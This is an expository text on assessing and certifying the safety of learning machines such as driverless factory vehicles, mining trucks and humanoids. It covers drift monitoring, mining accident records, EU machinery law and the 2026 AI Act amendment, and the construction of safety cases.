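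The index covers only the properties someone chose to sort by. If staff start wearing yellow vests under the same lamps, the index stays at 0. A site can guard against this by having someone check a random sample of the software's results each week. At the 98.2 percent accuracy in Negri's example, a sample of 500 contains 9 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 18 errors would be a reasonable alarm level. If accuracy fell steadily from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over 13 weeks, the expected count would pass 18 in the fourth week.

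### Fixed dates or triggers

A company can repeat its assessment on fixed dates or after specified events, such as an alarm from the drift monitor. A yearly review may pick up changes that nobody thought to monitor, but if a change happens at a random time, the next review is six months away on average. An event can trigger a reassessment the same day, but only if somebody has listed that kind of event in advance.

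*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, calls for approval before anyone changes the design or configuration of a driverless system, followed by a review and acceptance tests. It also calls for a log of every change and periodic reviews to find unauthorised changes.

Chambers recommends replacing one-time assessments with trigger-based and lifecycle-based ones, but warns that periodic and trigger-based reassessment can both miss some risks that vary over time. Chambers gives no example, but one would be low winter sun that blinds the vehicle's camera for 20 minutes each morning for three weeks. A review in June would find nothing. A monitor that averages over whole days may not react either, because 20 minutes is only 2 percent of a 16-hour working day. The risk could still be serious if the day shift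 walks in during those 20 minutes.

Small changes can also add up when none of them reaches its threshold, for example when the fleet grows a little, the light turns a little colder and someone narrows the aisle by half a metre. Using both methods and sorting the data by hour of the day both help, but neither would reliably catch this combination. The designer still needs fixed limits that hold when nobody has noticed a change.

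Chambers's hazard worksheet lists periodic software updates as an existing safeguard against drift. An update can correct drift, but it is also a new model, so it counts as a safeguard only if somebody assesses it first.

### Keeping learning within limits

The simplest way to limit learning is to freeze the parts that matter for safety. The vehicle may learn which route is quickest at shift change, but it cannot alter its speed limits, its protective field or the software that detects people. Evidence about the frozen parts then stays valid for longer.

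An assessment of a frozen detector does not stay valid forever. The detector can't adapt to colder light, so it becomes less reliable as the light changes. The parts of the machine that still learn can also make a frozen part perform worse. If the planner starts to prefer an aisle where maintenance staff often crouch, the detector will miss more people, even though nobody has changed it.

Developers can also run the new model alongside the old one, which is often called shadow mode. Both models receive the same sensor data, but only the old one controls the machine, while the computer records what the new one would have done. Suppose the two disagree in 40 of 100,000 encounters, and the new model is right in 30 of them. The new model is better on average, but if most of the other 10 involve crouching workers whom only the old model recognised, installing it would be a mistake. Engineers can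 find this out by reviewing the 40 recordings where the models disagree instead of all 100,000.

Comparing the old and new models in shadow mode will not find the cases where both are wrong. Shadow mode also works better for perception than for planning. A new planner might have taken a different aisle, and the recording can't show whom the vehicle would have met there or how they would have reacted.

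Regulators can also **approve a range of changes in advance**. In the United States, a medical-device manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

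A similar plan for the factory vehicle might allow retraining on images from new lighting, as long as the cameras and speed limits stay the same and the new model misses no more people on a fixed test than the old one. This would suit drift well, because engineers can predict the problem even when they don't know when it will occur.

A fixed test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a bad model has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 bad models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test images. The plan also covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so it doesn't help when a machine's learning takes an unexpected direction.

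### When a robot learns from its partner

A robot can learn from the people it works with, for example how much distance they want it to keep. The people adapt to the robot at the same time, so their feedback depends partly on what the robot has already learned.

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies of such robots in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Safety was rarely their main concern. One study measured whether people felt safe, one measured trust, and four looked at robot actions that affect safety, such as collisions. Ten studies had fewer than 25 participants.

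Their own experiment tested this feedback in virtual reality. Forty-four people sorted crates while a humanoid robot brought new ones and took the sorted ones away. They gave the robot a thumbs up or down for whether it kept enough distance from others. One group chose when to rate it, and the other received a prompt after every third crate.

| | Chose when to rate | Received prompts |
|---|---|---|
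| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average number of ratings | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of ratings that were positive | 78% | 93% |

Prompting participants produced more ratings with no clear increase in mental workload, but those ratings were much less informative about how safe people felt. Ratings that participants gave at times they chose themselves matched their later answers about safety considerably better. There was also weak evidence that these ratings reflected how close the robot had come to hitting the participant.

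The robot used ordinary navigation software throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how safe a robot would be after learning from these ratings. The simulation also stopped the robot whenever it came within a metre of anyone. Coroiu and colleagues suggest this may have made participants feel the distance was always technically sufficient.

The result is still a useful warning, because a robot trained on the prompted ratings would have learned that nearly everything it did was fine, including things that made people uneasy. Workers might also get used to a robot that passes close and stop objecting, and the robot could then learn to pass even closer. The minimum distance should therefore be set in the frozen part of the machine, and people's ratings should only be able to increase it.

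### What the accident records show

An accident is a reason to revise an assessment, and other companies' accidents can show what to look for. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's insurance records and has the largest set of robot injury claims so far. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers more serious accidents, using reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed the Western Australian regulator's summaries of incidents involving driverless mining trucks.

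| Record | Period | Total | Fixed robots | Mobile machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |
| US severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Western Australian haul-truck incidents | January 2010–May 2021 | 53 | | 53 |

In 85 percent of the Ohio claims, the worker missed at most a week of work. One claim involved a death and six involved permanent total disability. Suresh and colleagues also cite a separate count of 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017.

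Many claims had little to do with how a robot behaved. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and in at least 19 percent the robot had no power. These hazards belong in an assessment, but better software would not prevent them.

Mobile robots account for 6 percent of the Ohio claims and 30 percent of the severe accidents. This doesn't show that they injure people more seriously, because the reports of severe accidents cover later years, when mobile robots were more common, and neither study gives the number of robots in use. Fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet, which is consistent with vehicles hitting people or running over them.

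Ohio claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) gives the industry federation's latest worldwide count, but dividing one state's injuries by that count would produce a meaningless rate.

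The mining figures are more encouraging, although they come from the companies. At Jimblebar, where the two trucks later collided in the rain, the haul-truck incident rate fell by more than 90 percent over the four years that spanned the change to driverless trucks. Rio Tinto reports about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its manual ones. Removing drivers also means that fewer people can get hurt. Both trucks in the Jimblebar collision were driverless, and no one was present when they collided.

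Of the 53 incidents in Western Australia, 18 involved a person driving into a driverless truck's assigned path, and 7 of those ended in a collision. In another 10, trucks slid on wet roads. Worldwide, 1,070 driverless haul trucks were working in 2022, including 706 in Australia. The fleet had grown by 39 percent in a year, so the 2022 count is a poor basis for calculating an incident rate for a period that starts in 2010.

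Both American studies end before humanoids arrived in workplaces in any number, so the evidence on humanoid accidents is closer to anecdote. In September 2026 an engineer in China narrowly escaped serious injury when a Unitree robot kicked out during a test and almost hit him in the face, according to iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but anyone assessing a legged robot should now list kicks as a hazard.

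### An intersection that existed only in the software

One of the seven collisions shows how a change can invalidate an assessment. Hassall and colleagues date it to 2015, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote an incident summary that gives the date as 16 August 2014. This account follows *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, the state's mine-safety regulator.

Driverless trucks were hauling waste rock in an open pit on the night shift. The control-room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. Both the intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but no signs or markings on the ground showed drivers that the intersection was there.

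A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that could show the truck's assigned path, but was not fully aware of that path and did not know the truck was about to turn across the road. When the driver realised the truck was turning, they tried to swerve. The truck detected the cart in its path, but it was moving at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the driver.

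Nothing in this account had broken, so a parts-based analysis such as an FMECA would probably not have revealed the hazard. An STPA team would have had a better chance, because it would have considered when the command to turn is dangerous, such as when a nearby driver does not know about it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also recommend STPA and SAfER for incidents in which every component works as intended.

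Roads in a mine keep changing, so an assessment carried out before the trucks started work could not have listed this intersection, but it could have listed the type of hazard, a road that exists in the software but not on the ground. The best time to catch the hazard was when the new loop was released in the control system. WorkSafe WA names inadequate management of such changes as a contributory cause. A simple rule would have been enough: the system does not let a truck use a new intersection until someone at the site has confirmed that the signs are up. A lower speed limit for turns across oncoming traffic would have been a useful second measure, since it doesn't depend on anyone following the rule.

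The code of practice published the following year lists this hazard, the failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into an actual one, under its risks to consider.

Although the earlier mismatch was known, the reverse happened in May 2018, when someone set the wrong boundary while updating a driverless drill's working area. The cones on the ground were in the right place this time, but the drill followed the software, crossed the cones and entered an area where people were working. Workers called the control room, and the drill stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill. A team that had recorded the 2014 lesson as "put up signs at new intersections" would have missed this problem, while "check that the map and the ground agree after every change" would have covered both cases.

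The screens also remained a weak safeguard. In March 2016 another water-cart driver saw a driverless truck on the screen, judged there was enough room and collided with it. In June 2019 a third driver misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from the truck.

### Why the records are hard to use

Engineers cannot use these records to find out how often learned components injure people. The Ohio claims describe each injury in one to three sentences. Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot was in a cage in 55 percent of the claims, or whether it was switched on in a third of them. Descriptions this short are unlikely to include which version of the software was running or whether it had just been updated.

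Finding the claims was also difficult. A keyword search produced 2,399 candidates, and three reviewers read every description to identify the 1,076. An older US CDC article, *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, attributes such difficulty to the lack of standard codes for robot injuries. Shutske says that injury data systems have only recently changed to pick up incidents with farm robots and autonomous machines, so the change will not help with older accidents.

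Even a detailed report may leave out the software's role if investigators look only for failures. In February 2019, a driverless truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. The company's chief executive said that no failure of the autonomous system had caused the collision. That may be true in the narrow sense that every part worked as designed, but the truck still reversed into a vehicle that its laser sensors had reportedly detected.

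Near misses could supply much of the missing detail. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two driverless trucks stopped in December 2019 after a communications trailer failed, and two operators went to recover them. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, though they had not lost it themselves. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, the trucks sounded their horns and resumed their previous commands as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. Nobody was hurt, so an injury database would not show that the design allows switching off one vehicle to start another.

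Under the code of practice, Western Australian mines must report a driverless machine that starts without an all-clear or fails to stop on command, but a near miss with an oncoming vehicle is only "potentially reportable". In January 2018 a driver crossed an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck that had braked to avoid a collision. The driver didn't stop or report the incident, and it was discovered only when the recorded data was replayed. Companies could search such recordings for every hard stop near a person, so that they rely less on people to report themselves. Injured workers also have reasons to stay silent, and Suresh and colleagues mention fear of retaliation and lost working time.

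The hardest missing data to work around is the number of hours people spend near robots. Suppose injury claims halve over 20 years. If those hours doubled over the same period, each hour became four times safer, but if they fell by two thirds because robots had replaced people, each hour became 50 percent more dangerous. We can't tell which happened from the claims alone. Total operating hours, which manufacturers sometimes publish, aren't enough either, because they include time when nobody is near the machine. A vehicle that detects people could log how long it spends within a few metres of them, although the log would leave out anyone it failed to detect.

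## Legal duties and the case for putting a machine into use

Before a company can sell the factory vehicle in the European Union, it has to declare that the vehicle meets the law's safety requirements. From 20 January 2027, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) sets these requirements. It replaces a 2006 directive in which the European Commission had found gaps on AI and robotics.

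### Hazards that arise after the sale

The manufacturer's risk assessment follows much the same five steps as ISO 12100. The main addition is that it must include hazards that might arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, if those hazards are foreseeable when the manufacturer sells the machine. The introduction to the regulation, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duties by itself, extends this to software updates that the manufacturer already foresees.

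Suppose the factory vehicle learns quicker routes, as its manufacturer intended. The manufacturer can foresee that the vehicle will eventually find a shortcut between two racks where a worker has no room to step aside, so that hazard belongs in the assessment. Now suppose the vehicle also learns from its own camera images and gradually gets worse at recognising people who crouch. Nobody intended that, so the rule about intended evolution doesn't clearly cover it.

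Other requirements close much of this gap because they limit what the machine may do, whatever the cause. The manufacturer of a self-evolving machine has to design the control system so that:

- the machine cannot act outside its defined task and movement space
- neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning
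- somebody can correct the machine at any time

For the factory vehicle, an enforced map boundary, a fixed speed limit and a frozen protective field would do much to achieve this. The approach amounts to a legal duty to narrow the operating conditions, and it has the same weakness. A humanoid that takes open-ended spoken instructions has no obvious "defined task", and a definition broad enough to include everything it can do would restrict very little.

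Two general clauses limit these duties. First, most of the requirements apply only under conditions the manufacturer foresaw and in "foreseeable abnormal situations". Storm damage in a forest is surely foreseeable, so a harvester manufacturer that never asked a forester about it would probably struggle to use this clause as a defence. Second, where the state of the art does not allow full compliance, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. De Koning and colleagues found that existing technology could not reduce the risk of automatic log feeding enough, so a manufacturer might argue that it had done as much as anyone could.

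### Safety functions in software

Under the new regulation, software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately. The manufacturer has to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, the requirement on errors is very hard for a learned component to meet, since every such component makes some errors. This is a practical reason to put a fixed safety layer underneath the learned component.

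The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions installed after the sale, covering five years from each installation. Self-evolving machines must, in addition, record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. These records would show which software was running when someone got hurt, which is missing from most of today's accident data. However, the regulation requires both records only so that a national authority can check compliance, on a reasoned request, and it gives injured workers and safety researchers no right to see them.

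### Outside certification of learned safety components

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. The exceptions include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For these, the manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a government to check products. The body can examine the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single machine. If the system is built into a machine, the body has to assess only that system. A component that has already passed on its own does not need a second certificate.

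The manufacturer needs a notified body if a learned component performs a safety function, such as camera software that decides when the vehicle stops for a person. A learned planner that only chooses routes does not trigger this duty if a conventional scanner stops the vehicle. This gives manufacturers a useful incentive to keep AI out of safety functions, although a bad route can still put people in danger.

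The European Union regulation is less clear about a detector that its developer trained and then froze. Its list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour". Its introduction exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen neural network meets the first condition but arguably not the second. If frozen networks are exempt, a manufacturer could avoid certification by switching off learning before the sale, even though a frozen detector can miss a crouching worker as easily as one that still learns.

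A separate rule limits this loophole. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Until such standards exist, a company that sells a frozen detector as a separate product would therefore need outside certification, but a vehicle manufacturer that builds its own frozen detector into the vehicle might not need it.

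A notified body has less interest than the manufacturer in a favourable result, but it has no better data on how often a learned component fails. The regulation allows the Commission to put a type of machine that poses a serious risk on the strict list because risk assessment methods for new technology are uncertain.

### What a supervisor may do

For a driverless vehicle or harvester, the regulation describes a *supervisory function*, which lets a person watch the machine remotely without watching it all the time. A machine that needs this function must not run while the function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.

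The machine has to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders. Depending on the risk assessment, it must also work inside an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both. These rules fit the evidence on human reaction times well. Designers of all machines also have to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" as far as they can.

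One duty goes beyond what current technology can reliably do. The information sent to the supervisor must alert them to "unforeseen or dangerous situations" that need intervention. For the harvester, this includes a trunk under tension that its software has never encountered. Unfamiliarity detectors still miss many failures, so a manufacturer that installs one cannot honestly promise that it will always send the alert.

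The supervisor may use the remote controls only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while the protective devices work. Read literally, this rule blocks the remote stop command when the camera picture fails, which is when a supervisor may want it most. The sensible design is for the machine to stop by itself when the picture fails, if stopping is safe. The emergency stop must still work at all times.

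### When a change makes somebody the manufacturer

A change to a machine already on the market is a *substantial modification* if it meets all of these conditions:

- somebody makes it physically or digitally
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk
- it makes one of two remedies necessary: a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength

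Anyone who makes the change professionally then takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment for the affected machine. The table shows how the definition applies to the factory vehicle.

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs a retrained planner that it planned before the sale | No | The original assessment should already cover it |
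| The factory fits a tall rack, and the vehicle needs extra weight to stay upright | Yes | New stability measure |
| A contractor raises the top speed, and the vehicle needs another scanner and a modified safety controller | Yes | New protective device that changes the safety system |
| The factory retrains the planner to yield less often, and new floor markings are enough to compensate | Probably not | The risk rises, but neither remedy is necessary |
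| The vehicle learns a more dangerous route by itself | Unclear | No person made the change |

The fourth row shows a weakness in the definition, which depends partly on the type of remedy and not only on the size of the danger. Retraining could double the number of people the vehicle fails to yield to without legally making it a new machine. The employer would still have to protect its workers, but nobody would have to repeat the manufacturer's assessment.

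The last row is harder because the duties fall on a "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and a vehicle is neither. The original manufacturer probably stays responsible, since it chose to sell a machine that learns and had to limit what the learning could change.

### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act, with strict rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules would have applied to AI safety components in machinery alongside the machinery regulation, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of them do not apply directly.

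Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 24 July as the date of publication, and the law took effect three days later. The machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

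The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation through a *delegated act*, a law it makes under powers from Parliament and the Council. Under the adopted text, these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

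The change was meant to avoid duplicate rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object that the change leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime. In their example, a forklift's AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. The driver and safety representatives have no record they could use to find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

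The objection is partly right. The machinery regulation has no detailed rules on training data, and its records are for the authorities, so the driver in the example still could not demand them. The AI Act already had ways to combine paperwork under the two laws, which weakens the argument about duplication.

But Ståhl and Romani overstate the immediate loss when they write that the AI Act's duties "no longer apply" to these components, because the high-risk rules for AI in products had not yet started. They were due in August 2027, and the same amending law postponed them to 2 August 2028 for the products they still cover. If the Commission meets its deadline with equally strong rules, taking machinery out of the high-risk rules will add no further delay. But the Commission may be late or weaken the rules, or Parliament or the Council may object to the delegated act. If machinery had stayed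 under the AI Act's high-risk rules, they would have started on the set date without another law.

Until official standards for high-risk AI exist under the machinery regulation, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act, and the authorities will presume that its AI meets the corresponding machinery requirements. Ståhl and Romani accept that this provides some continuity, but argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. The adopted text supports them, because a presumption of compliance is of little use before there is a requirement to comply with. The AI Act's standards may also be late, since the European Union gives delays in preparing them as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

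### Where automated machines struggle to conform

De Koning's six areas of difficulty include run-time failures, algorithmic failures and intended behaviour derived from data. Each causes a different legal problem, as the factory vehicle shows.

In a run-time failure, an overloaded computer might send the stop command too late. The manufacturer can address this with established methods, such as a separate safety computer with a guaranteed response time. In an algorithmic failure, camera software might label a crouching worker as a box. The rule on errors in control logic covers this, but no test can guarantee that it won't happen. The planner that takes the blind corner fast is an example of intended behaviour derived from data. It isn't clear that this would legally count as an error, since the software did what its training rewarded.

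In KAN's *Driverless mobile machines*, Jean-Christophe Blaise of the French occupational safety institute INRS writes that safety scanners cannot cover every scenario a moving machine may encounter. Until a technical solution makes these machines completely safe, Blaise wants somebody to determine whether compliance with the regulation "can be guaranteed at all". Complete safety may be too strict a standard, because the regulation requires manufacturers to minimise the risks they cannot eliminate. Blaise also warns that companies already sell driverless machines labelled as compliant, although the technology is not yet mature. Buyers should therefore study the floor, lighting, humidity and flow of people before buying, and expect to need clear aisles, signs and training as well.

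### Duties in Britain, the United States and Japan

EU machinery law puts the heaviest burden on the manufacturer, before the sale, though employers there also have duties. British workplace law puts more weight on what the employer does after the sale. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must protect workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in court it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Regulations from 1999 also require the employer to review its risk assessment when there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid. This duty to review suits machines that learn, because it applies whether or not anyone foresaw the change.

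In the United States, factory robots do not need federal approval before sale. The main duty comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A breach is much harder to show if neither the employer nor its industry knew of the danger. A company may therefore escape this duty if its robot is the first to injure someone in a new way, but a company whose robot later causes the same kind of injury probably cannot.

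Japan's workplace safety rules require employers to put a fence or enclosure around an industrial robot, or take other suitable measures, if contact could endanger workers. In 2013 the labour ministry clarified that people may share the space with the robot if a risk assessment shows that contact would not endanger them. Because a company can remove the fence based on this assessment, a mistake in it is especially serious.

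### What a safety case contains

EU machinery law asks for technical documentation and a signed declaration, but a pile of test reports does not explain why a machine is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has five main ingredients:

- a **claim**, such as "the vehicle stops before it reaches a person in the aisle"
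- an **argument** that explains why the evidence supports the claim
- **evidence**, such as braking tests
- **assumptions**, such as a dry floor
- **counter-evidence**, meaning anything that weakens the claim, such as a near miss

The argument is easy to overlook. A test in which the vehicle stopped 300 times for an upright dummy is good evidence that it will stop for upright people. Anyone who applies that result to crouching people has to argue that the scanner detects them equally well, and a reviewer can then challenge that step.

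Researchers at the University of York have written guidance for building such cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), known as AMLAS, covers one learned component at a time, in six stages. The right-hand column applies these stages to the vehicle's person detector.

| Stage | What the developer has to justify |
|---|---|
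| Scope | What the vehicle's safety requires of the detector, and where it will work |
| Requirements | How often it may miss a person, at what distance and in what light |
| Data | That the training images include enough people who crouch, kneel or carry boxes |
| Learning | The choice of model and the way of training it |
| Verification | That it meets the requirements on images the developers did not use in training |
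| Deployment | That it still works on the vehicle's own computer and cameras, and that somebody monitors it |

This order exposes gaps early. If the requirements do not mention crouching people, nobody will check whether the data include them, and a good test score will hide the omission. The developer can use the guidance to record a target for how many people the system may miss, but the guidance cannot supply the right number.

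A vehicle with a good detector can still be unsafe, so in 2022 York published a companion guide for whole systems, known as SACE. It starts with the operating conditions and dangerous scenarios, then covers design, failures and testing. One of its eight stages covers what happens when the machine leaves the conditions it was designed for. A team that follows the guide therefore has to argue that the machine will detect this and reach a safe state, instead of assuming that it will stay within those conditions.

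### A case for the factory vehicle

A safety case for the vehicle might begin with this claim: "On the marked aisles of this factory, at no more than 0.5 metres per second, this vehicle with this version of its software is acceptably safe for the people who walk and work there." The place, the speed and the software version are all part of the claim, so if any of them changes, the claim has to be reassessed. The table gives four supporting claims.

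| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Worksheets from two methods; a simulation search that found planted flaws | Cleaners and maintenance staff took part | Workers may change their habits |
| The vehicle stops for anything the scanner detects, whatever the planner commands | Component failure rates; braking tests with the heaviest load | Dry floor; maintained brakes | Someone may lean in above the beam |
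| In an unforeseen situation, the vehicle stops or any contact causes at most a bruise | Tests with deliberately bad planner commands; contact-force measurements | No pinch points; a stable load | The load may fall on someone |
| The case stays valid after changes | Drift alarms; software version records; checks of the map against the floor | Staff report changes to the site | Several small changes may add up |

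Nobody can list unforeseen situations in advance, so the argument for the third claim has to rest on limits that hold in all of them. Engineers can test those limits by replacing the planner with a program that gives the worst commands it can, such as driving at full speed towards a dummy, and checking that the safety layer still stops the vehicle.

Some illustrative figures show why the claim has to mention bruises. Suppose the vehicle meets 0.3 new situations an hour, as in the earlier estimate from its log. In one of every 1,000, somebody is where the scanner cannot detect them, and in one of every 100 of those, the vehicle drives into them. The expected rate is

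0.3 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ contacts per hour

or one in about 333,000 hours. A fleet of 50 vehicles that each work 4,000 hours a year would hit someone about every 20 months. A claim that the vehicle never touches anyone would therefore be false, but a claim that contact at this speed causes no serious injury may be defensible. It stops being defensible where a worker could be trapped against a rack, so the case has to keep the vehicle out of such places.

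The same argument would fail for the harvester and the humanoid because they can seriously injure people even at low speed. For these machines, the third claim would depend mainly on keeping people out of reach.

### Arguing for the answer you want

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias is worse when the company writing the case wants to sell the machine, as it usually does. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

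The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers that a careful one would have revealed. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades. A manufacturer whose robots have worked for years without a serious injury could easily make the same assumption.

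Supporters of safety cases reply that the format can work against the bias if authors have to write down their doubts. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute build the argument around reasons why a claim might be false. Confidence grows as the team rules these out, and any that remain stay visible. For the vehicle, "someone may lean in above the beam" would stay open until a second sensor or a test dealt with it. An independent reviewer can then challenge the argument at its weakest point, which is much harder to do with a set of certificates.

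This reply is convincing about the format, but less so about the people who fill it in and review it. A team can fill the column of doubts with problems it has already solved, and a reviewer who depends on the manufacturer for the next contract may not check it closely. Nimrod's safety case had independent advisers, and the inquiry criticised them too.

A company can at least measure how well its reviewers do, the way Huck and colleagues tested their simulation search. Suppose somebody plants ten errors in a draft safety case, such as a braking test with the wrong load, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft had about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, and six are still in it. That estimate is probably too low, because people can only plant errors they can think of, and reviewers may be more likely to miss the kinds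 nobody thought of.
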